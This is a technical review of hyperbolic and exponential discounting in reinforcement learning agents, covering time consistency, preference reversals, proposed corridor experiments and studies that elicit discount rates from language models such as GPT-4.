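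An agent that meets the lever n steps before the fork would give up at most 15/(n + 5) − 10/(n + 2) in reward to pull it. This limit is 0.07 at five steps, peaks just under 0.17 at about eleven, and falls to 0.08 at fifty, where both rewards are too distant to be worth much. At four steps it is zero, and any closer the agent would not pull the lever even if doing so took away no reward. At the fork the agent would give up as much as 2 to reopen the closed branch, so the commitment works only if reopening it is impossible or takes away more than 2.

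Kurth-Nelson and Redish studied the same layout, in which an agent chooses between a state that offers both rewards and a state that offers only the larger, later one. Their model predicts that the time between commitment and choice matters most to very impatient agents, which place little value on committing just before the choice but a high value on committing well in advance. Whether the model predicts commitment also depends on the exact shape of the discount curve. For two people whose measured curves had nearly identical best-fitting hyperbolas, it predicted that one would want to commit and the other wouldn't.

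The naive agent would not give up any reward for the lever, because it expects to take the 15 anyway. It can also lose reward by starting plans that it later drops. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise one step later for −16, and receive 30 the step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the naive agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home, having lost 1. The sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. An agent that sticks to the preferences it had at the start, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, buys the membership and exercises.

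An agent can act like the sophisticated one without predicting its own later choices. The µAgents of Kurth-Nelson and Redish learn from what happens after each choice. If the population keeps taking the 10 at the fork, they learn that the open fork leads to 10 and the closed one to 15. Ten steps earlier, the closed fork then has the higher value, so the population chooses it and commits itself to the 15. Q-learning with many discount factors gives a similar result when every Q-value is updated towards one shared next action. If the Q-values converge, each action is the best one given what the agent will do afterwards, which is Skalse and Abate's definition of a sophisticated policy.

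### Discounting that depends on the agent's age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a general rule for which agents keep their plans. They allow an agent to use a different discount function at every age. Let d_a(t) be the weight that an agent of age a gives to a reward due on date t, with both counted from the agent's first step. A restarting clock is the case where d_a(t) depends only on the remaining delay t − a, which Lattimore and Hutter call sliding. They prove that an agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age a, there is a constant c_a such that

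d_a(t) = c_a × d_0(t) for every date t from a onwards.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant doesn't change which plan is best, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two dates changes as the agent ages. Then there are two rewards, one for each date, that make the agent prefer one when it is younger and the other when it is older.

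In the corridor, an agent prefers the 15 when the weight on its date is more than 10/15, or 0.67, of the weight on the date of the 10. For the restarting hyperbola, this ratio falls from 12/15 = 0.80 at the start to 2/5 = 0.40 at the fork, so the agent's preference switches to the 10 on the way. For the hazard-updating agent, the ratio stays at 0.80 because its constant c_a is 1 + ka, which reaches 11 at the fork.

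If the clock also restarts, only exponential discounting satisfies the condition, which is Strotz's result in discrete time. Otherwise, any initial discount function is consistent as long as the agent keeps the weights attached to calendar dates. For example, an agent that cares equally about rewards up to a fixed date and ignores later ones is consistent, but one that cares equally about rewards within the next H steps is not, because its last date moves forward at every step.

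Such an agent can even switch from the impatient choice to the patient one. Suppose the agent in the corridor counts only rewards at most four steps away. Three steps before the fork, the reward of 10 is within range and the reward of 15 isn't, so it plans to take the 10. At the fork both are within range, so it takes the 15.

A consistent agent that discounts hyperbolically becomes more patient with age. For the hazard-updating agent with k = 1, one step of delay reduces a reward's value by half at the start of the corridor but only by a twelfth at the fork. If the agent numbers its first step 1, its weights are 1/t. This is a limiting case of power discounting, which weights date t by t^(−β). *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) recommends power discounting because the designer doesn't have to fix a planning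 horizon. Growing patience may or may not be desirable. It means that two copies of an agent that started at different times will make different choices about the same rewards.

An agent can lose much more reward through inconsistency than it does in the corridor. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can stop at once for a reward of 1/2, after one step for 2/3, after two for 3/4, and so on. An agent that counts only the current and next steps plans to wait one step and then stop. At the next step it again prefers to wait one more, so it never stops and earns nothing. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4. Lamont and colleagues report that, at one setting, a hyperbolic planning agent planned at every step to start working towards a large reward on the next step, and never started.

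Lattimore and Hutter also measure the loss from inconsistency as regret, which is the value of the agent's best plan at the start minus the value of what it actually does, both measured by its initial discount function. For the naive agent in the corridor, regret is 1.00 − 0.83 = 0.17, the same as the most the sophisticated agent would give up for the lever ten steps before the fork. They prove that regret is small if the discount function changes little from one age to the next, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function, for instance, can't cause serious reversals.

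Lattimore and Hutter model an agent that knows it is inconsistent as a series of players in a game, one for each age, each choosing one action by its own discount function. A plan is an equilibrium if no player wants to depart from it when its turn comes, and they prove that at least one equilibrium always exists. In the corridor, the player at the fork takes the 10, and the earlier players choose their actions expecting that. But a problem can have several equilibria with different rewards. The stopping example has two, and the agent earns 1/2 in the one where it stops on odd-numbered steps and 2/3 in the one where it stops on even-numbered steps. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as one more reason to give agents a time-consistent discount function.

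### Why the current state is not enough

The hazard-updating agent's choice depends on how much time has passed, which a policy assigning one action to each state ignores, as noted in the previous section. At the fork, the agent takes the 10 if it started there, because its k is still 1, but takes the 15 if it started ten steps earlier. Skalse and Abate prove that some environments have no resolute policy that depends only on the current state.

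The problem arises only when the agent can reach the same state at different ages. If the agent always enters the corridor ten steps from the fork, its position determines its age, and the rule "take the 15 at the fork" carries out the plan. Skalse and Abate show that naive and sophisticated policies that depend only on the state always exist when episodes have a maximum length, so a state-only policy suits an agent with a restarting clock. Fedus and colleagues use a restarting clock. If one of their agents had learned exact hyperbolic values with k = 1, it would compare 5 with 3 at the fork however long it had been walking.

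In general, an agent needs the time as an input to keep to a plan. Skalse and Abate's resolute Q-function takes the time as well as the state and action, so a table of its values may need a separate entry for every step at which the agent could reach a given state.

An agent with many exponential Q-values can use the clock by multiplying the weight on each Q-value by γ^τ at age τ. With k = 1, all the weights are equal at the start, and after ten steps the weight on discount factor γ is γ^10. At the fork, the reward of 10 then has a combined value of 10 × ∫₀¹ γ^11 dγ = 0.83, and the reward of 15 has a combined value of 15 × ∫₀¹ γ^14 dγ = 1.00. These are the same values the rewards had at the start of the corridor, so the agent takes the 15. Where more choices lie ahead, the Q-values must also depend on time, because they have to describe the time-dependent policy that the agent will follow.

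### Time in a continuous-time equation

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, make the value function depend on time as well as state. Their agent acts continuously in a world whose dynamics it knows. The value of state x at time t is the highest expected total of future rewards, with a reward at a later time τ weighted by S(τ)/S(t). S(t) is the probability of surviving until t, so this ratio is the probability of surviving until τ given survival until t. The ratio also satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, with the constant 1/S(t).

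In continuous time, the counterpart of the Bellman equation is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. For this value function it is

h(t) × V(x, t) = max over actions u of [R(x, u, t) + ∂V/∂t + M(x, u, t)],

where h(t) is the hazard rate the agent expects at time t, R is the rate of reward, and M is the expected rate at which V changes because the state moves. With exponential discounting, in a world whose rules don't change, h is constant and the ∂V/∂t term disappears, so value depends only on the state. With a hyperbola, h(t) = k/(1 + kt) falls over time, and the agent can find one action best early on and another best later in the same state.

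Schultheis and colleagues solve the equation with a neural network that takes the state and the time as inputs. They train it on randomly sampled states and times to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. They use a more general curve, S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−c), which is the ordinary hyperbola when c = 1 and b = 1/k. In tasks that never end, steady positive rewards have an infinite total value if c is 1 or less, so their experiments use c above 1.

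In one simulated task, an agent chooses between spending its income for an immediate reward and investing it to earn interest. It spends at first and invests later, once it has survived long enough to expect a low hazard. In another task, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large reward far away on the other. It goes to the small reward, stays for a while, then leaves for the large one. With exponential discounting, the learned values don't change over time.

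Schultheis and colleagues call these changes preference reversals, and they criticise the fixed policy of Fedus and colleagues for being unable to produce them. But their own agent planned from the start to go for the larger reward once the danger seemed lower. A reversal, as the term is used here, requires a change of choice between the same two dated rewards, so the agent with the fixed policy reverses and theirs does not.

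### Inferring the discount function from behaviour

Schultheis and colleagues also infer the discount function from behaviour. They assume they know the rewards and the general form of the function, but not its parameters b and c. They observe the states and times at which a decision-maker switches from one action to another. At a switch the two actions must be equally good, so they look for the parameters that make the Q-values of the two actions as close as possible at every observed switch. To learn which way to adjust the parameters, they differentiate the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with respect to them and solve the resulting equation with a second neural network.

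The tests used simulated decision-makers, with some noise added to their switching times, and no data from people or animals. Across a grid of candidate parameters, the error was low near the true values and its gradients mostly pointed towards them. The method assumes that the decision-maker follows the best time-dependent policy, so it doesn't show whether a given subject has a restarting clock.

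The corridor shows why that assumption matters. A restarting hyperbolic agent is indifferent when it is 5 − 1/k steps from the fork. If an observer offers a sophisticated agent the lever at each step and the agent stops accepting it four steps from the fork, the observer can infer that k = 1. But an observer who sees only that an agent chooses the 15 at the fork can't tell whether it is an exponential agent with γ above 0.874, a restarting agent with k below 0.2, or a hazard-updating agent that started ten steps before the fork with k = 1.

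Inferring the rewards as well is harder. Evans and colleagues infer an agent's rewards, discounting and type (naive, sophisticated or consistent) together from its path. In one example, the simulated agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, and their model still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. A model with no time inconsistency gave the opposite result. Skalse and Abate prove that if a second discount function discounts the first step differently from the agent's own, then in nearly every environment, any set of rewards has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the agent's function but different behaviour under the second. Even with unlimited data on a hyperbolic agent, an observer may therefore be unable to predict what it would do if it discounted exponentially.

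An experimenter can learn more about an agent's clock by varying where the agent starts. A restarting agent with k = 1 takes the 10 whether it starts at the fork or ten steps before it, and an exponential agent also makes the same choice from both starts. The hazard-updating agent takes the 10 if it starts at the fork and the 15 if it starts ten steps before it. To detect the restarting agent's reversal, the experimenter also needs to find out what it planned, for example by offering it the lever on the way to the fork.

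## Experiments with trained hyperbolic agents

In theory, a hyperbolic agent that measures delays afresh from each step reverses its choice. To observe this in a trained agent, an experimenter must offer it the same two rewards from at least two distances and let it change its choice. Researchers have trained hyperbolic agents on toy paths, simulated levers, investment problems and Atari games, but mainly to test whether the agents learn accurate values or earn high scores. An experiment can test either without giving the agent a chance to reverse its choice.

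### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues tested their agent in Pathworld, where it chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so path 4 gives a reward of 4 after 16 steps and path 6 gives 6 after 36. The agent trains without hazard to maximise hyperbolically discounted reward. The test removes the discounting and adds a hidden hazard rate, drawn for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. On average, path i is therefore worth i/(1 + 0.05i²).

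The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 estimated these values with a mean squared error of 0.002. The closest exponential agent, with γ = 0.975, had an error of 0.566. Most of that error comes from the long paths. Path 15 is worth 1.22, for example, but the exponential agent values it at 0.05.

The two agents would still do equally well, because the agent with γ = 0.975 chooses path 4, which ties with path 5 for the best value, 2.22. Its poor estimates would matter only if the best paths were missing. If only paths 2 and 9 were available, it would take path 2, worth 1.67, while the hyperbolic agent would take path 9, worth 1.78.

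Fedus and colleagues also gave the agent the wrong value of k. The table below shows the errors they reported, and its last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Discount function | Mean squared error | Path it favours | True value of that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 | 4 or 5 | 2.22 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 |
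| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | 6 | 2.14 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 7 | 2.03 |

They conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's belief about the hazard is somewhat wrong. The table supports this only in part. The well-tuned exponential agent has a lower error than two of the three mismatched hyperbolic agents, and it chooses a better path than all three. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was only slightly lower, at 0.235 compared with 0.266 for the agent with γ = 0.975. The stronger argument for hyperbolic discounting is that a badly chosen γ can produce a much larger error, such as 4.029 in the uniform case with γ = 0.99.

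Agents in Pathworld make only one decision, so they cannot reverse their preferences. Adding a shared corridor before the paths would make a reversal possible. With k = 0.05, an agent at the start of the paths prefers path 4 to path 6, with discounted values of 2.22 and 2.14. If the corridor were longer than four steps, the same agent would prefer path 6 on entering it and path 4 at the end.

### Atari games

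Fedus and colleagues then added ten discount factors to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent for Atari games. The modified agent, which acted on hyperbolic values, outscored Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

Unlike Rainbow, the modified agent learned Q-values for several horizons and acted on a hyperbolic combination of them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned the same ten sets of Q-values but acted only on the set with the largest discount factor. This agent outscored Rainbow on 39 of 60 games, did worse on 18 and tied on 3. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, and the difference between them was not significant. The gain over Rainbow therefore seems to come from learning several horizons at once, which may help the network form a better representation of the game.

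This result is unsurprising, because they expect hyperbolic discounting to help only where the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent must choose between small rewards nearby and large ones far away. The main source of risk they identify in these games is that the emulator ignores the agent's action and repeats the previous one with a probability of 0.25.

An Atari agent makes thousands of decisions, so it could have reversed its preference many times. But its score doesn't show which reward it preferred a few steps before taking one, and the games rarely offer the same pair of rewards at a series of known distances.

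### Simulated levers

Kurth-Nelson and Redish ran the adjusting-delay test, which compares rewards at several delays, on their population of µAgents. Each indifference point is a pair of delays at which the simulated animal presses two levers equally often over 300 trials.

Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 10 after delay D₁ and a reward of 20 after delay D₂. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 is indifferent when 10/(1 + D₁) = 20/(1 + D₂), or D₂ = 2D₁ + 1. The slope of this line, 2, is the ratio of the rewards. For an exponential agent, D₂ exceeds D₁ by a constant at indifference, so the slope is 1. The population of µAgents produced the hyperbolic slope.

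A slope above 1 implies a static reversal. The hyperbolic agent will wait up to 2 extra steps for the larger reward if the smaller one is 1 step away, and up to 11 if it is 10 steps away. If the rewards are always 5 steps apart, the agent takes the smaller reward (10) when it is 1 step away and the larger reward (20) when the smaller one is 10 steps away. Ainslie and Herrnstein found the same pattern in pigeons.

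The test can't show a dynamic reversal, though, because once the simulated animal has pressed a lever, the reward arrives after the delay whatever it does next. The experiment shows that the population discounts hyperbolically when it chooses, but not whether it would stick to a choice it was free to change.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish's precommitment layout, like the corridor with a lever, adds the missing decision of whether to close off the smaller reward in advance. An agent that closes it off in advance, but takes it when it is available, has shown both of the preferences that make up a reversal.

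Whether an experimenter would notice this depends on how the agent turns values into actions. The simulated animal of 2009 chose each action with a probability proportional to its total value across the µAgents. Under this rule, with k = 1, the population in the previous section's corridor would take the reward of 10 at the fork in 5 of every 8 trials, because the two rewards are worth 5 and 3. Ten steps earlier, the open fork would be worth 0.90 and the closed one 1.00, so the population would commit to the closed one 53% of the time. Telling that apart from an even split would take about 2,600 trials. An agent that always chose the option with the highest value would commit every time.

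### Agents that know the time

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discount functions with aversion to risk. Its agent learns the whole probability distribution of its future reward instead of just the average, and can then favour safer outcomes. An objective of this kind applies to the total reward of an episode, including rewards the agent has already collected. The agent therefore keeps a running total, the stock. With d(t) as the weight of a reward t steps after the start, the stock changes after each reward R according to

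C_(t+1) = (C_t + R) × d(t)/d(t+1).

The division by d(t+1)/d(t) expresses past rewards in the units of the current date. The total outcome, as valued at the start, is then d(t) × (C_t + G_t), where G_t is the future reward discounted back to step t. The state, the time and the stock are enough to pursue the original objective, and if the episode has a known last step, the agent can work backwards from it. If it is neutral to risk, this reduces to

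Q_t(s, a) = R + [d(t+1)/d(t)] × max over a′ of Q_(t+1)(s′, a′).

The discount weights depend on the time since the start of the episode, so the agent keeps to its initial plan, like the resolute agent of the previous section.

Like Schultheis and colleagues, the paper argues that a policy that ignores time cannot capture preference reversals. In its example, the choice between 1 dollar at step t and 1.10 dollars at step t + 1 depends on t. Changing t changes the dates of both rewards, so a switch in the choice is not a reversal in the sense used here.

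Another of the paper's examples does contain a reversal, though the paper lists only the values at the start. An agent on a grid can move only up or right, and six cells on the diagonal end the episode. The third cell takes 6 moves to reach and gives a reward of 40 or 10 with equal probability. The fifth takes 10 moves and gives 70 or 20, also with equal probability. The agent values an uncertain reward G at −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)], where β measures its aversion to risk. This value is below the average reward when outcomes vary. With β = 0.5 and k = 1, the fifth cell is the best target at the start, with a value of 3.23 compared with 2.90 for the third. Two moves later, an agent with a restarting clock would value the third cell at 3.84 and the fifth at 3.80, and would switch to the third.

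### Saving for two goals

The paper presents its investor experiment as evidence of reversals. The agent starts with wealth of 100 and chooses among 15 portfolios in each period. If it has enough money, it can buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end. In the main comparison, the early goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the late one 2,000.

Over 30 periods, the risk-neutral hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 43.8% of episodes, the exponential agent with γ = 0.99 in 27.5%, and an agent that didn't discount in 22.8%. The hyperbolic agent bought the late goal in 58.7% of episodes, less often than the other two. Over 10 periods, all three agents bought the early goal in 24% to 28% of episodes. Agents that maximised the average of their worst 10% of outcomes nearly always bought the early goal when they could, whichever discount function they used.

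Impatience alone explains the result over 30 periods, which the paper attributes to both impatience and preference reversals. The agent can earn rewards on only two dates, so a risk-neutral agent's choices depend only on the relative weight of those dates. The hyperbolic agent gives the late goal 0.70 times the weight of the early one, and the exponential agent with γ = 0.99 gives it 0.86 times the weight. An exponential agent with γ = 0.976 would have the same ratio as the hyperbolic agent and rank every investment plan the same way.

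The 10-period and 30-period problems together could have distinguished hyperbolic from exponential discounting, because the matching exponential agent needs γ = 0.964 in the 10-period problem. But the comparison included only γ = 0.99 and no discounting. Even a better comparison would have shown a difference between agents, not an agent changing its plan, because each agent knows the time and follows the plan it made at the start.

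### Time consistency on Atari

The paper compares a time-consistent agent with several others on 50 Atari games. All the hyperbolic agents use ten discount factors and k = 0.05. The time-consistent agent adjusts the weights on its Q-values according to its age, as described in the previous section, while the inconsistent one keeps them fixed. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with three runs per game.

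| Compared with | Does the other agent know the time? | Games in which the time-consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, time-inconsistent | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, time-inconsistent | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten horizons, acting on the largest γ | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One horizon, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

Telling the inconsistent agent the time removed more than half of its median disadvantage. The remaining 8% gap is evidence that consistent weights help, but not necessarily by preventing reversals. After 1,000 steps, the time-consistent agent's effective k has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.001. Ignoring the cap on γ, it gives a reward 100 steps away 91% of the weight of an immediate one, while the inconsistent agent still gives it 17%. Atari scores don't depend on when a player earns the points, so a more patient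 agent may do better even if neither agent ever reverses its preferences.

The exponential agents would have been a better control if they had also received the time as an input, since it clearly helps in these games. The agent that acts on the largest γ is patient from the start but lacks this input. The paper also clips rewards during training, which in the usual version makes every positive reward count as 1. The agent then can't tell a small reward from a large one, so it has few choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards to reverse.

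### A test that would settle the matter

The corridor from the previous section, with rewards of 10 after 1 step and 15 after 4, could serve as the test. Each training episode starts at a random distance from the fork. In some episodes the agent must choose its branch at the start and can't change it. In others it walks to the fork and chooses there. After training, the experimenter stops learning and records both kinds of choice at every distance. Episodes should last equally long whichever reward the agent takes, as the pigeons' trials did, so that taking the earlier reward doesn't lead to more episodes.

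The binding choices are needed because a naive agent has no reason to give up reward for a commitment. They show which reward an agent prefers when both are still distant, whether or not it foresees its later choice.

| Agent | Binding choice ten steps before the fork | Free choice after walking ten steps | Free choice when starting at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
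| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic, restarting clock, k = 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic, clock running from the start, k = 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Only the restarting agent's free choice differs from its binding choice after the same walk. An experiment that compared only the first and last columns would wrongly count the time-consistent hyperbolic agent as reversing its preference.

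Adding an optional lever that closes the branch to the reward of 10, but reduces immediate reward by 0.1, would then show whether the agent anticipates its reversal. A sophisticated agent should pull it ten steps before the fork but not three steps before. The lever would also distinguish between learning rules. An agent whose Q-values all learn from one shared next action should pull it, while an agent whose Q-values each learn from their own best next action should never do so, because it overvalues the open fork.

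The exponential control needs the same network, ten horizons and information about time as the hyperbolic agent. Its γ should be close to 0.874, the value at which an exponential agent is indifferent between the rewards. An agent with γ = 0.5 strongly prefers the reward of 10 at every distance, so its consistency would be weak evidence of how often network errors can change a choice.

### How approximation error can imitate a reversal

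An exponential agent with γ = 0.87 should prefer the 10 at every distance. At the fork, the 10 is worth 8.70 and the 15 is worth 8.59, a difference of 0.11. Ten steps earlier, both values are smaller by the same proportion, at 2.16 and 2.13, and the difference is only 0.027. If the network overestimates the 15 by 0.03 at that point, the agent will choose the 15 if it has to commit then, but take the 10 if it chooses at the fork. This would look exactly like present bias, even though the agent's discount function has no such bias.

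The difference between the two discounted values shrinks by 13% with every step of distance, but the network's errors need not shrink as fast. An exponential agent that is nearly indifferent between the rewards is therefore most likely to choose wrongly when they are far away. Errors that shift both estimates equally don't affect the choice, which depends only on the difference between them.

Incomplete training can cause a switch in the opposite direction from present bias. With γ = 0.9, an agent should always take the reward of 15. But learning carries a reward's value back through the corridor about one step at a time, and the 15 is three steps further away than the reward of 10, so for a while the agent may choose the 10 from far away and the 15 at the fork. The direction of a switch therefore helps to identify its cause.

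Errors can also hide a real reversal. The hyperbolic agent in Pathworld had a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. With a shared corridor of 5 steps, path 6 would lead path 4 by only 0.016 at the entrance, too little for such an agent to detect reliably. With a corridor of 20 steps, the lead would be 0.15. Path 4 leads by 0.08 at the end of the corridor, so an agent with that accuracy should usually make both choices correctly in the longer corridor.

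The best way to tell a real reversal from an error is to predict where the choice will change. In the corridor, a restarting hyperbolic agent is indifferent 5 − 1/k steps before the fork, which is one step for k = 0.25, three for k = 0.5 and four for k = 1. If the reversal comes from the discount function, independently trained networks should switch near the same point, and that point should move as predicted when k changes. Random errors should produce switches at different distances and in both directions. An agent that stores its values in a table instead of a network is a further check, because the corridor is small enough for it to learn nearly exact values.

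## Discount rates and curves measured in language models

A language model has no built-in discount function, so researchers ask it about payments at different dates and infer a function from its answers. Economists call this elicitation and have long used it on people. The inferred function depends on the model but also on the questions, the curve the researcher fits and how the model handles multiple-choice prompts.

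### Ways of asking

In a forced choice, the researcher offers a language model two payments and requires it to name one. Language models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, so the researcher repeats the question and records how often the model chooses each payment.

Models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of its content on a fifth of trials, and follows a preference on the rest. If the smaller-sooner option always came first, the model would choose the two options equally often only when its underlying preference favoured the later one 62.5% of the time, so it would look more impatient than it is. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes this error, because the choices then split evenly when the underlying preference does.

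Titration varies one of the amounts until the choice switches. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered models 1,000 dollars after a delay or a smaller sum now. The sum at which the model takes the immediate money half the time is the immediate equivalent of the delayed 1,000 dollars. If it is 920 dollars for a delay of one month, a hyperbola with k = 1,000/920 − 1, or about 0.087 per month, and an exponential with γ = 0.92 per month both fit exactly. For a delay of a year, the hyperbola predicts an immediate equivalent of 489 dollars and the exponential predicts 368, so several delays must be tested to tell the curves apart.

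Budget allocation lets the respondent divide a sum between two dates. Suppose each of 100 tokens is worth 1 dollar today or 2 dollars in a month, and the respondent spends them all on today, receiving 100 dollars. In another round, each token is worth 2 dollars today or 1 dollar in a month, and the respondent spends them all on the later date, receiving 100 dollars in a month. In each round, 50 tokens would have bought the other round's outcome, so no stable preference for more money over less explains both choices.

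A common consistency score is the largest share of each budget that a researcher can keep without such contradictions appearing. It is 0.5 in this example and 1 for a respondent who never contradicts an earlier choice. The score measures coherence rather than patience, so someone who always takes the money today and someone who always waits both score 1. A present-biased respondent also scores 1 if every round concerns the same two dates.

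Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) cite the study among experiments in which language models chose rationally in small, constrained tasks, but consider the range of choices narrow.

### From noisy answers to a discount rate

To turn forced choices into a discount rate, researchers need a model of the noise. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, borrowed one from experiments on people. They assume exponential discounting, so a payment of r after t months has the present value

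V = r/(1 + ρ)^(t/12),

where ρ is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 100%, money a year away is worth half as much as money now. The probability of choosing the later payment is

P(later) = V_later^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ)).

The parameter μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero, the respondent nearly always takes the payment with the higher present value. When μ is very large, the respondent takes each payment half the time.

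Take 1,000 tokens in one month against 1,500 in thirteen months, with ρ = 100%. The later payment has 0.75 times the present value of the earlier one, so the respondent chooses it 24% of the time if μ = 0.25 and 43% if μ = 1. If the later payment is 3,000 tokens, it has 1.5 times the value, and the shares are 84% and 60%. The researcher looks for the ρ and μ that make all the observed answers together most probable, by maximising

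ln L = Σ [y ln P(sooner) + (1 − y) ln P(later)],

where y is 1 if the respondent took the earlier payment and 0 otherwise.

In the experiment, the later payment equals the earlier one plus interest at a yearly rate i over a gap of g months. The formula then simplifies to

ln [P(later)/P(sooner)] = (g/12μ) × ln [(1 + i)/(1 + ρ)].

The model chooses the earlier and later payments equally often when the interest rate offered, i, equals its discount rate, ρ, whatever the gap between the payments. An estimate of ρ is therefore most reliable when some of the interest rates offered are above ρ and others are below it. The time before the earlier payment does not affect the choices, as must be the case for an exponential discounter.

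### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Goli and Singh tested two OpenAI models, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The earlier payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later payment came after one of nine further delays, from 1 to 36 months, and included interest at one of seven yearly rates, from 5% to 200%. This gave 63 combinations, with later payments ranging from 1,004 to 27,000 tokens.

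Goli and Singh asked the questions in 22 languages, using GPT to translate them. The models sometimes declined to take part, saying that an AI has no preferences, so the researchers edited the conversation to begin with the model agreeing to answer as a survey participant. They reversed the order of the options in half the trials and collected 100 answers per cell and language from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4, which cost more.

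GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% made almost no difference. With language and gap held constant, an extra 1,000 tokens changed the share of later choices by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. No exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounter behaves this way, so Goli and Singh did not estimate a discount rate for the model.

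They then offered GPT-3.5 two different amounts on the same date, and it took the larger one 74% of the time. They conclude that its preferences are lexicographic, meaning that it compares dates first, and amounts only when the dates are equal. A model that strictly followed this rule would never take the later payment and would always take the larger of two payments on the same date. A model that followed the rule on half the trials and answered at random on the rest would take the later payment 25% of the time and the larger same-date payment 75% of the time, close to the observed shares.

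GPT-4 chose the later payment only 16% of the time. By that average, GPT-3.5 looks more patient, but GPT-4 did respond to interest, so its discount rate, ρ, could be estimated. The estimate exceeded 100% a year in every language, while human studies over similar periods had all found rates below 100%.

Paying in tokens does not fully explain the high discount rates, which also appeared with national currencies. The estimate was 119% with US dollars in English, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier experiments on people, and 129% with Danish kroner in Danish, compared with 25% and 28% in two studies of Danes.

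The size of the token estimates is less certain than their direction. Goli and Singh pooled the languages into two groups, with 95% confidence intervals of 172% to 195% for one and 195% to 221% for the other. The highest interest rate offered was 200%, so the estimates lie at or beyond the edge of the data and depend heavily on the assumed exponential form.

Comparing the two groups of languages tests whether patience is linked to how a language marks the future. German speakers can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow" in the present tense, while English usually requires a marker such as "will". Some economists have found that speakers of languages like German save more and plan further ahead. In the ten languages of this type, GPT-4 had a lower discount rate than in the other group, and GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 2.8 percentage points more often.

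This is weak evidence that the models learned an effect of grammar. Individual languages differed far more than the groups did. GPT-4 chose the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, and the ranking of languages changed with the model and the prompt style. The amount and subject matter of a model's training text also differ between languages.

Goli and Singh also asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision before choosing. It then chose the later payment 34.5% of the time and responded more strongly to interest. Its estimated yearly discount rate fell from near 200% to between 121% and 137% in the first group of languages and between 130% and 147% in the second.

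The explanations mentioned risk more often as the gap between the payments grew, and urgent needs more often as the interest rate rose. GPT-4 mentioned risk about 21% less in languages with a strong future tense. Goli and Singh suggest that attitudes to risk may explain the difference in patience between the language groups. But the model was less patient in the languages where it mentioned risk less. If worry about risk made it impatient, one would expect the reverse. Goli and Singh conclude that GPT's answers are useful for generating hypotheses to test on people but misleading as a measure of preferences.

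Goli and Singh set the earlier payment a month away to keep present bias out of their estimates. With that front-end delay, β cancels out, so their design could not have revealed present bias, and their high discount rates are not evidence of it.

### Immediate equivalents in nine models

Ross and colleagues asked models to choose between money now and 1,000 dollars later. The delay ranged from one month to 50 years, and the immediate payment from 0 to 1,000 dollars. Each model answered all 217 questions 100 times.

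Models first had to pass a competence test. The immediate amount a model treated as equal to a delayed reward had to fall as the delay grew, so a model that valued $1,000 in 20 years at $50 today but $1,000 in 50 years at $100 today would fail. Models also had to prefer some money to none, however long the wait.

Of the nine models, only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models failed because they sometimes chose 0 dollars now over money later. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B failed because their answers did not fall steadily with delay.

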